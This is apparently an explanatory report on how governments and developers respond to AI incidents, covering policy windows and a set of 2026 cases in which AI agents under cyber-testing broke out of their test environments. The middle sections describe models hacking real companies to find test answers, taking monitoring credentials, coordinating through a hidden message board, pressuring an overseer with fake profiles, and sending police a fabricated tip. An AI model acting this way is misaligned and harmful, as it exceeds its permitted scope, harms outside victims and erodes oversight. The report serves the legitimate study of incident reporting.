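# Policy responses to AI incidents and the political window they open

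## AI incidents, warning shots and policy windows

An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system leads to harm or to a breach of the limits set for it. A chatbot can cause one by giving a patient dangerous advice, and an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can cause one by leaving its test environment and entering another company's network. Developers respond to incidents by repairing, restricting or withdrawing the system. Governments may investigate, give orders or pass laws, and they occasionally negotiate with one another. Research on these responses draws on computer security, disaster studies, and political science research on why governments take up some problems and not others.

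In the weeks after a public failure, a government can sometimes pass major changes that it could not have passed the month before. Political scientists call such a period a policy window, a short time when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. The idea has been tested for AI since July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported an autonomous agent inside its systems and OpenAI disclosed that its own models were the intruder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts the incident.

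### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Governments have a shared set of definitions to draw on, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, start from harm. In their definition an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

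- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The detailed terms define the listed harms broadly. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and a company's financial or reputational loss counts as harm to property. Training a model on copyrighted text can be an incident even before anyone has used the model.

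An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms, including a near miss. Perset and Aranda also grade events by severity. An incident is serious if, for example, someone dies or infrastructure is irreversibly damaged, and it is a disaster if it disrupts a whole community and may exceed that community's capacity to cope. Several small incidents can together count as a serious one, and each country may set its own threshold for "serious".

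These definitions work better for faulty products than for agents that evade their controls. If an agent bypasses its operator's restrictions and a technician catches it before it does any damage, the event is a hazard under the OECD's wording, the same category as a design flaw that has never caused a problem. But anyone worried about losing control of AI would consider the breach itself the bad event. A breach of set limits should therefore count as an incident whether or not it causes damage, and "near miss" should mean an event that involved neither harm nor a breach but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of either.

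A rule that applies only after harm occurs delays the response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a framework that would avoid this delay in a few cases. It would trigger international escalation at once if an AI system helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were removed from the developer's control, or if the developer lost control of the system. The rationale is that there is little time to intervene and no single actor can see the whole danger. Other events would be rated on a five-level scale of harm, and near misses would still count if they exposed a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share.

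The OECD tries to count AI incidents as well as define them. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events daily into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. If articles about the same event point to different labels, the event gets the most common one. The methodology puts the number of incidents and hazards found at around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, so the totals deserve little weight. More fundamentally, the monitor can only register what journalists report, so it misses failures that developers keep quiet.

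That limit is less of a drawback for studying politics. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and found that some took a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and some faded. Those shares are decent evidence of what the public, and therefore a minister, is likely to have heard about, though they are poor evidence of how often each harm occurs.

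### Warning shots, fire alarms and focusing events

With ten or thirty AI incidents a day, most do not affect politics. Writers on AI risk have several terms for the rare event that does, but use them inconsistently, as the research group AI Impacts notes in *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023).

The term "warning shot" causes the most confusion because people use it in two senses. In the strict definition that AI Impacts quotes, a warning shot is a global catastrophe that makes human extinction less likely, because it leaves people more worried about the next catastrophe. In AI governance, the term usually means an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future risk believable to people who can act. If one person has a pandemic in mind and another a break-in at a single company, they can disagree about whether warning shots work simply because they mean different things. The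 looser sense is the useful one for policy, since nobody can make plans that rely on a global catastrophe to teach people about risk.

A fire alarm does not require any harm. AI Impacts takes the term from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He argues that an alarm creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable". Common knowledge means that each person knows of the danger, knows that the others know, and knows that the others know this about one another. People in a room slowly filling with smoke may learn little about the fire from the bell, but once it rings they can all leave without looking foolish. An AI incident could frighten every official and still fail as a fire alarm if each believed the others were calm.

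"Focusing event" comes from political science and has the most careful definition of the group. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, introduced it in 1984 for anything that gives a problem the push it needs: a disaster, a symbol that catches on, even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. Thomas Birkland's own definition, from 1997, is the one that disaster researchers use, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, set it out in full. A potential focusing event must be:

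- sudden
- relatively rare
- harmful, or revealing of possible future harm
- concentrated, in its actual or possible harms, on a definable place or community of interest
- news to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time

The word "potential" is there because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will command.

DeLeo and colleagues tested whether COVID-19 met the definition, using a case study and counts of disease mentions in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. The pandemic had a profound effect on the congressional and media agendas, but it did not meet the definition because it came on slowly, experts had expected something like it, and its harm was not confined to one place. Governments usually learn of slow problems through accumulating statistics, without the shock of everyone discovering them at once. Much of what worries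 people about AI, such as the gradual increase in models' capabilities, is also slow.

Attention does not guarantee a change in policy. DeLeo and colleagues contrast the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with school shootings in the United States, which rise to the top of the agenda but seldom change the law. When an issue is bitterly divided, rival camps flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which one-off events tended not to open policy windows, while repeated experience of the same problem did. If that holds for AI, a series of moderate incidents may do more to open a policy window than one spectacular failure.

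A "risk awareness moment" is a point in time after which concern about extreme AI risk is so high in a particular audience that extreme countermeasures become possible, though not inevitable. It requires a change of belief but no particular event, so the cause could be an accident, a book or a gradual shift in opinion. The audience has to be named because different measures need different people's support. An agreement among laboratories might need only their leaders to be convinced, whereas national regulation needs people in government and perhaps voters. Some audiences may never reach such a moment if AI develops faster than they revise their views. Those that do may still fail to act, because they cannot trust a rival to keep an agreement or because the news that alarmed them also showed them how valuable the technology is.

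History gives little support to the idea that more harmful events bring larger policy responses. AI Impacts lists the cloning of Dolly the sheep, made public in 1997, and mad cow disease as contributors to the public opposition that ended in a de facto European moratorium on genetically modified crops. Dolly's cloning hurt no one and had little to do with those crops. COVID-19 killed millions and may have come from a laboratory, yet AI Impacts records no significant change in policy on risky virus research as a result. The list is rough, and AI Impacts says it checked some cases only lightly, but the contrast is too large for light checking to explain.

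### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon argued that three processes run through government side by side, mostly at their own pace, and that big changes happen when they meet. He called these processes streams, and his account is now known as the multiple streams model. In this model, policymaking doesn't follow the textbook sequence in which officials notice a problem, commission options and choose the best. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that these steps can come in any order, and that the solution often exists before anyone is looking at the problem.

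In the problem stream, conditions compete to be seen as problems when statistics get worse, programmes report failures, or a focusing event occurs. All of these need interpreting. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, distinguish uncertainty, which more information reduces, from ambiguity, which it does not. After an AI agent breaks into a company, investigators can eventually establish what it did, but more evidence will not settle whether the episode was a cybersecurity lapse, a product defect or an early case of lost control. Each interpretation points to a different ministry and a different remedy. Herweg and colleagues call the people who promote such interpretations problem brokers.

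The policy stream consists of proposed solutions, which civil servants, academics, legislative staff and interest groups circulate, criticise and trim over years. A proposal tends to survive if it is technically feasible and affordable, fits the values of specialists in the subject, and has some chance of winning support from elected politicians. Because this work is slow and attention shifts quickly, solutions have to be ready in advance. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists.

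The politics stream consists of who governs, what organised interests want and what officials take the public mood to be. An election can transform it overnight. When political conditions are unfavourable, a good draft law addressing a well-understood problem can go unpassed for a decade.

Policy entrepreneurs, who may be individuals or groups, join the streams. They keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has just gained the government's attention. Often the proposal predates the problem and was written for another purpose. Herweg and colleagues add a second role, the political entrepreneur, who holds an elected leadership position and is willing to assemble a majority. A think tank can be a policy entrepreneur but not a political entrepreneur.

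A policy window opens in the problem stream when a crisis occurs or a statistic worsens, and a government that fears for its re-election is then very likely to act. A window opens in the political stream when a new government takes office or the public mood shifts. A new proposal, however clever, does not open a window by itself. A proposal that succeeds at this stage only comes up for decision, and its sponsor must still win the votes through concessions and package deals.

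Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. *Assessing and opening policy windows*, the Commons Library's summary of Kingdon for campaigners, lists the usual causes: the problem seems to have been fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves office, people conclude that the effort is going nowhere, or no single proposal wins out over the others. The first cause is relevant to AI because a developer that patches its system within days can make a problem look solved while the underlying weakness remains.

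Kingdon developed the model by studying policymaking in Washington, and researchers have since applied it to at least 65 countries. Whether it fits authoritarian states matters for AI because a treaty without China would leave out one of the leading developers. Herweg and colleagues hypothesize that problem brokers in such states will address the leadership rather than the public, and that officials will report a natural disaster more readily than a failure of the government's own policy. They also hypothesize that censorship may let a government ignore a focusing event entirely.

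Specialists in the model acknowledge that researchers use its terms without agreeing on their definitions. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis), which found 334 articles applying the model between 2014 and 2022, repeats this complaint from an earlier review. It is also easy to say afterwards that a stream was "not ready", so the model is more useful as a checklist than for forecasting.

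### The release of ChatGPT as a policy window

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and about 100 million people were using it within two months. The release was not a disaster, and it only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, it suggested future harms, and officials and the public learned of it at the same time, but those harms were not concentrated on a particular place or community. The release is closer to what Kingdon calls a powerful symbol, because ministers could now try out on a phone what had been a subject of abstract argument.

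Policy entrepreneurs moved quickly, and thousands of researchers signed open letters about the risks of AI. EU legislators amended the draft AI Act, which had been under negotiation since 2021, to cover general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Several governments set up AI safety institutes, small public bodies that test advanced models. In November 2023 Britain convened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risk. The declaration created no legal obligations, and no binding international agreement on the most capable models followed.

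The problem was equally visible in all of these cases, so the problem stream cannot explain why some measures passed and a binding agreement did not. The European Union already had a bill that legislators were working on. A safety institute needed a budget and staff, and a declaration needed signatures. A binding agreement would have needed a worked-out text, a way to check that rivals were complying, and leaders who wanted to be bound.

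The decisive gap in 2023 was the missing politics stream. The policy stream was also thin, with no treaty draft that the main powers had discussed and revised. That mattered less, because governments can draft quickly when they want a result, as they did within months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. But no leader of a major AI power took on the political entrepreneur's job of building support for binding limits, and Washington and Beijing each had reason to fear that the other would cheat. The two gaps are hard to separate, since few experts spend years on a treaty text that no government has asked for, and critics of the multiple streams model have long doubted that its streams are independent. Either way, greater alarm about AI would probably not have been enough to produce a treaty in 2023.

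The path from a failure to a binding rule has five steps: disclosure, action by the developer, government orders, legislation, and treaty. Each step depends on persuading different people, from a company's security staff at the first to rival governments at the last. The response lag is the time between an incident and the date a measure addressing it takes effect.

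## How an AI failure is detected, attributed and disclosed

Before anyone can respond to an AI failure, someone has to notice that a system did something it shouldn't have, work out whose system it was, and tell the people who can act. In 2026 these steps took ten days in the best-known case and several months in most of the others.

### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face was the first victim to disclose the attack publicly. AI agents broke into its servers over the weekend of 11 July, apparently after several days on the open internet, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese AI model. On 16 July it published a notice about an attack by an autonomous agent. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's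 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been measuring how well they could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and went into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's security team had also noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing it when the two companies first spoke.

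The scale of the breach took longer to emerge. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the main figures. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken full control of at least one. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

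OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records of more than 141,000 test runs. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that it had found three cases in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests.

Days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, published a case of its own. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, described in a congressional letter that Rep. Casar's office published, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used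 fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

Meta and Google followed, according to the Associated Press's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test run by Irregular, a start-up that does security testing for AI developers. On 18 September, and only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular.

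Anthropic had meanwhile found a fourth intrusion, from January. The AI agent used in its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious.

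On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had reached no personal data. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after finding the breach before telling the government, and then did so by email to a general public inbox. The company later apologised.

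On 25 September OpenAI reported that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways, but found no sign that they had compromised any. The same day Transluce, an outside research lab, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models the next day.

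The last disclosures in the series came on 9 October. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. It filed 20 visa applications with the State Department, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was trying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police dated the tip to 18 July and said it had gone to spam.

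| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | Public disclosure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Weekend of 11 July | Hugging Face detected it | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named its models, 21 July | 5 days; 10 days to name the culprit |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | One in June | Anthropic's search of 141,000 test runs | Anthropic, 30 July | At least 30 days for the June case |
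| Meta's intrusion | – | Company announcement | Meta, 5 August | – |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | Anthropic, 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
| Google's three intrusions | May | Newspaper inquiry | Google, 18 September | About 4 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI found it and told the government | Albanese, 24 September | 98 days |
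| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, late September | Anthropic and the State Department, 9 October | About 5 months for the earliest |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, late September | Anthropic and the police, 9 October | 83 days |

(The Associated Press timeline gives no date for the Meta intrusion.)

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that caught the intruder itself. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their system for more than two months, with no way of telling that a machine had written it. They learned this from Anthropic, just as the Australian government learned of its breach from OpenAI. Detection therefore depends mostly on developers reading their own transcripts, and Anthropic began its large search only because a competitor had been exposed. Even a diligent search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did, so a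 single search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened.

Before 2026, AI incidents were normally reported after long delays. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from a public database and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. They also warn against using the number of incidents to measure danger, because it depends on how often the systems fail, how widely people use them, and how likely anyone is to notice and report a failure. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and researchers can use the state's records of miles driven to calculate collisions per mile.

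The 2026 incidents took place from January to August, but sorting them by date of disclosure makes it seem that AI agents suddenly started misbehaving in July. Much of the July surge comes from people starting to look for incidents. The few rates available are hard to compare. AISI switched on internet access and saw unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs, counting any action that went out of bounds and affected outsiders. In its first search, Anthropic counted only break-ins and found them in about one in 47,000 of the runs in which it thought the model might have got online.

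### Whose model it was, and whose fault

Attribution means establishing, to the satisfaction of those who must act, that an AI system caused an event and whose system it was. Hugging Face could tell within days that its attacker was an autonomous agent, but it couldn't identify the agent's owner from its own logs. The developer had that evidence. Hugging Face also got some early details wrong, and on 30 July it corrected its account of which outsiders had been involved, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The maintainers of the hacking benchmark that OpenAI was using had played no part, and an unknown third party had set up testing software that seemed to point to someone else.

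Once the owner is known, people still disagree about the cause. Some blame the models themselves for pursuing a goal by means their developers never wanted. OpenAI partly accepts this view. Its August report concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions) as of security. The behaviour behind it had appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

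Critics of the industry mostly blame careless engineering, and Anthropic's four intrusions support them. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when a configuration mistake had connected it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that "the cause was not a model deciding to break out." Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, and Irregular said it was the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

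Bad engineering explains how most of these models reached the outside world, but it explains less of what they did there. AISI's model had internet access in all 43 runs and went out of bounds in nine, so the set-up alone did not determine the result. No one told the visa model to switch from a practice form to a live one. The Hugging Face case is the hardest to blame on misconfiguration, because OpenAI had given its models no direct internet access and they found a way to get it. Both the engineering and the models' own behaviour seem to have contributed. Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity firm, told PBS in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that an AI system free to choose how it reaches a goal will predictably take steps its owners didn't expect. Developers can therefore foresee this kind of behaviour, which gives them less excuse for a poorly isolated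 test.

A desire for publicity is a poor explanation for these disclosures as a whole, even though a model that can hack a well-known company sounds impressive. OpenAI did use its July notice to dwell on how advanced its models' abilities are and to invite security teams to apply for access to them. But a company seeking attention wouldn't wait for a newspaper to call, as Google did, or report a breach to a government's general inbox.

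Outsiders have had limited means of settling the dispute. OpenAI's July notice left out so much that other AI executives publicly pressed for more, and as of 24 July neither company had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a joint 91-page analysis on 26 August. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. That period covers the events leading directly to the break-in, but not the earlier weeks, from May onwards, when the behaviour developed and OpenAI might have stopped it.

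### Reporting rules and their triggers

By the summer of 2026, California and the European Union required developers to report some AI incidents, but these rules brought none of that summer's incidents to public attention. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that the public learned of them from AI companies, a breached company, government testers and independent researchers.

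| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Law |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Law, from the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Law, from the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Law |
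| EU code of practice | The same, sorted by type of harm | 2 to 15 days for a first report | Voluntary |
| White House demand of 9 October | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | No stated penalty |

California's deadlines are short enough, but few incidents trigger them. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that only one trigger in the law applies before anyone has been hurt, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The statute limits even that trigger to behaviour that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had used a hidden message board to coordinate their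 attack, but California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

New York and Illinois require faster reporting than California but define a reportable incident in nearly the same way, so reports will arrive sooner but will still be very rare. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out its law matter well beyond the state, and the similarity of these definitions is one reason to accept that argument.

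The EU's law covers a wider range of harms. It defines a serious incident to include harm to someone's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. Hugging Face didn't obviously suffer any of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office anyway. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

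The code of practice spells out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harms. The Hugging Face break-in would fit the five-day category fairly well.

The US federal government had no rule for reporting AI incidents until Anthropic's October disclosures. On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. ("Super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's term for AI in general since September 2026.) The leaders' statement, which described the process as "not optional", is printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White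 House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

A legal basis for this duty is hard to find. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The statement cites no statute and sets no penalty, but appeals to national security and to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies. Ten days before the statement, the administration had released an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president had praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The demand is best understood as political pressure, and its effect on a company may depend on how much that company wants the government's goodwill. In mid-October the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting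 process.

At about the same time three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that is more careful than any of the laws about what counts as an incident. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident by three conditions:

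- One or more AI agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agents to take them.
- The actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures, "explicit or implicit", that the operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight.

An event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The definition excludes cases where an agent follows a hacker's hidden instructions, because someone directed the action. The AI system is the source of a control incident, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target.

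Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive on the websites it visited, but it hadn't forbidden filling in forms. A company could therefore argue that the false police tip broke no rule. The tip plausibly still counts under the federal definition, which covers "implicit" limits, because any sensible person would understand that the task excluded inventing evidence in a murder case. The guidance also lists exploiting a misconfigured system as a possible control incident, so a company can't dismiss an event simply by blaming the engineers.

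Anthropic's four break-ins are harder to classify. The operator had told the model to break into something, and the model did so but treated a real target as simulated. The action was "uninstructed" if the instruction was to hack a simulation, but not if it was simply to hack. The drafters probably meant to include such cases, but a company's lawyer could plausibly argue that they didn't.

The recommended practices are all optional, and some directly address problems from the summer. Developers should set up a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents, which would help a victim that suspects an AI agent but doesn't know whose it is. They should keep evidence and reconstruct what the agents did. They should also secure and test their monitors, a sensible precaution after agents gained access to the credentials of OpenAI's monitoring tool. In the final stage, developers should tell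 affected parties, the government and the public.

### Harm that builds up

Reporting rules generally cover an event only if it is serious enough on its own. This works for a break-in, but it misses harms made up of many small events. To study this problem, Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through an escalation framework of eight criteria, which takes the same approach as the international framework with immediate triggers and a five-level harm scale. The framework escalated five incidents to the international level, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three.

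The framework worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI. It had more trouble with sexual deepfakes made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate two or three on the five-level scale, and the framework escalates only at level four. It caught the case only because one criterion groups incidents with the same root cause and rates them together. California's law has no such provision, and the EU's mentions harm at scale without specifying how to detect it. European financial regulation does better because it already requires banks to count related computer failures together.

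The same approach would have helped with the 2026 intrusions. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed eight of them between July and September, all of which occurred in tests connected with Irregular. Each company's report on its own describes a modest lapse, but a regulator that received early reports of each intrusion and compared them could have seen a common source well before Google's disclosure.

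Some harms do not occur as distinct events. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly half a million people, show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Counting that figure as an incident would trigger an alert every week, which people would soon ignore, but not counting it would leave the regulator with nothing to act on. Gomez and colleagues propose following the example of banks, which tolerate a normal level of fraud and escalate when losses rise above it. For AI, an unusual change in the rate or severity of harm would trigger escalation.

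The test was small, and the same people designed the framework and chose the ten cases, so it gives little indication of how often a real regulator would miss something. But the Grok case is enough to show that a rule that looks at events one at a time can miss a large harm. Before the fix could work, companies would have to agree on what to measure, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently use different categories for psychological harm.

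### The cost of a candid report

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that these details are just as useful to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has reason to keep its report vague or delay it.

There is some evidence that disclosing an incident brings a company more scrutiny. OpenAI notified the EU voluntarily, or at least without a clear duty to, and an investigation followed. Anthropic published its July incidents, and members of Congress sent it an oversight letter that drew on its own account. After Anthropic replied, Rep. Casar's office sent a follow-up letter asking again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed odd network activity before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for checking the logs. These are fair questions, and answering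 them is in the public interest, but a rival might conclude that it would face less scrutiny by staying silent.

Companies also face criticism for staying silent or disclosing late. Albanese complained publicly that OpenAI had taken too long, and the Philadelphia police called Anthropic's two-month delay "unacceptable". Criticism has been the main penalty so far because the law offers few others. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access, and it is unclear who that would be when a model acts by itself.

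Criticism of the delays combines slow detection with slow disclosure. Anthropic took about ten weeks to discover the false tip and perhaps a week or two to report it. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about a breach it had already found. California's deadlines run from discovery, so OpenAI would have missed a 15-day limit, had the law covered the incident, while Anthropic might have met it. These deadlines also give developers a reason not to search their transcripts, because the reporting period begins only once they discover an incident. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

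Governments could encourage candour by promising not to use a report against the company that files it. In November the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That source is a software vendor's news page, which is thin support for such a significant change. Companies would have reason to want the promise in writing, because one of the task force's co-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which sues companies. A federal promise also wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

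GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and that governments find ways to reward early, candid reports. It also wants incidents to be investigated properly, since the EU doesn't require an independent outside investigation. Much of this has a precedent in aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, so that faults can be fixed before they kill anyone.

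Near-miss reporting for AI would have a volume problem. Anthropic's wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second look, and no agency could read even a small fraction of them. Somebody would have to decide which near misses are worth reporting, but the federal guidance leaves a common severity scale to future work.

Early reporting would also mean accepting mistakes. Hugging Face's first notice was short and tentative, and the company later corrected both the length of the attack and the account of who was involved. OpenAI has admitted that it should have given Australia its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. But a later correction can look like an attempt to mislead, so protecting companies that make honest errors in a first report would speed up reporting more than a shorter deadline would, without excusing them for the incident itself.

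## What developers do after a failure

A developer can respond to a failure within hours, because it doesn't need a vote or a court order to change its own system. Its options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are:

1. **Statement.** It costs little beyond the legal risk of whatever the company admits.
2. **Investigation.** It takes staff time and may turn up more failures.
3. **Restriction.** The company removes one feature or ability, such as internet access, and leaves the rest running.
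4. **Rollback.** The company replaces the faulty version with an older one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering.
5. **Delayed release.** The company forgoes income from a finished model while its rivals catch up.
6. **Paused training.** The company postpones its next model, and possibly the models after it.

Whether pausing training costs more than delaying a release depends on the circumstances. A training pause costs fairly little if the chips and staff have other useful work to do, and a long enough release delay can cost more than a short training pause.

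### How often companies respond

Most AI failures draw no public response from the company responsible. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed a March 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. The copy held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The database's editors had tagged 48 incidents (5 per cent) and 163 reports as having a response, meaning that someone allegedly responsible for the system had publicly acknowledged what happened. The editors only began tagging responses in 2023, which lowers the figure, but even among incidents added since then the share is just 5.8 per cent.

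Richards and colleagues did not find that companies responded more often when they were publicly known to have built and run the system. Many incidents in which a large technology company was both developer and operator drew few formal responses or none, while deepfakes by unknown makers produced the strongest demands for action and new laws. The severity of the harm and the identity of the victim did make a difference. Victims that were organisations tended to get a more substantial response, such as a formal investigation, where individual users might get a blog post. This evidence is tentative because it rests on 48 cases from a database that depends on what journalists cover and what a few busy contributors submit. But it is consistent with what happened in 2026, when the victims included companies and government agencies and the developers responded with long technical reports.

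Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a much broader definition of a response. They took 9,705 entries from three collections of AI incidents, chose one news article for each, and had a language model extract any action the article reported. They could classify 6,893 entries, or 71 per cent. The gap between 71 and 5 per cent comes mostly from what each study counted. The larger figure includes lawsuits, regulators' actions, advice to users and flat denials by the company.

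The researchers started from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, compiled at MIT, and had to add four categories to describe what people do after a failure:

- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
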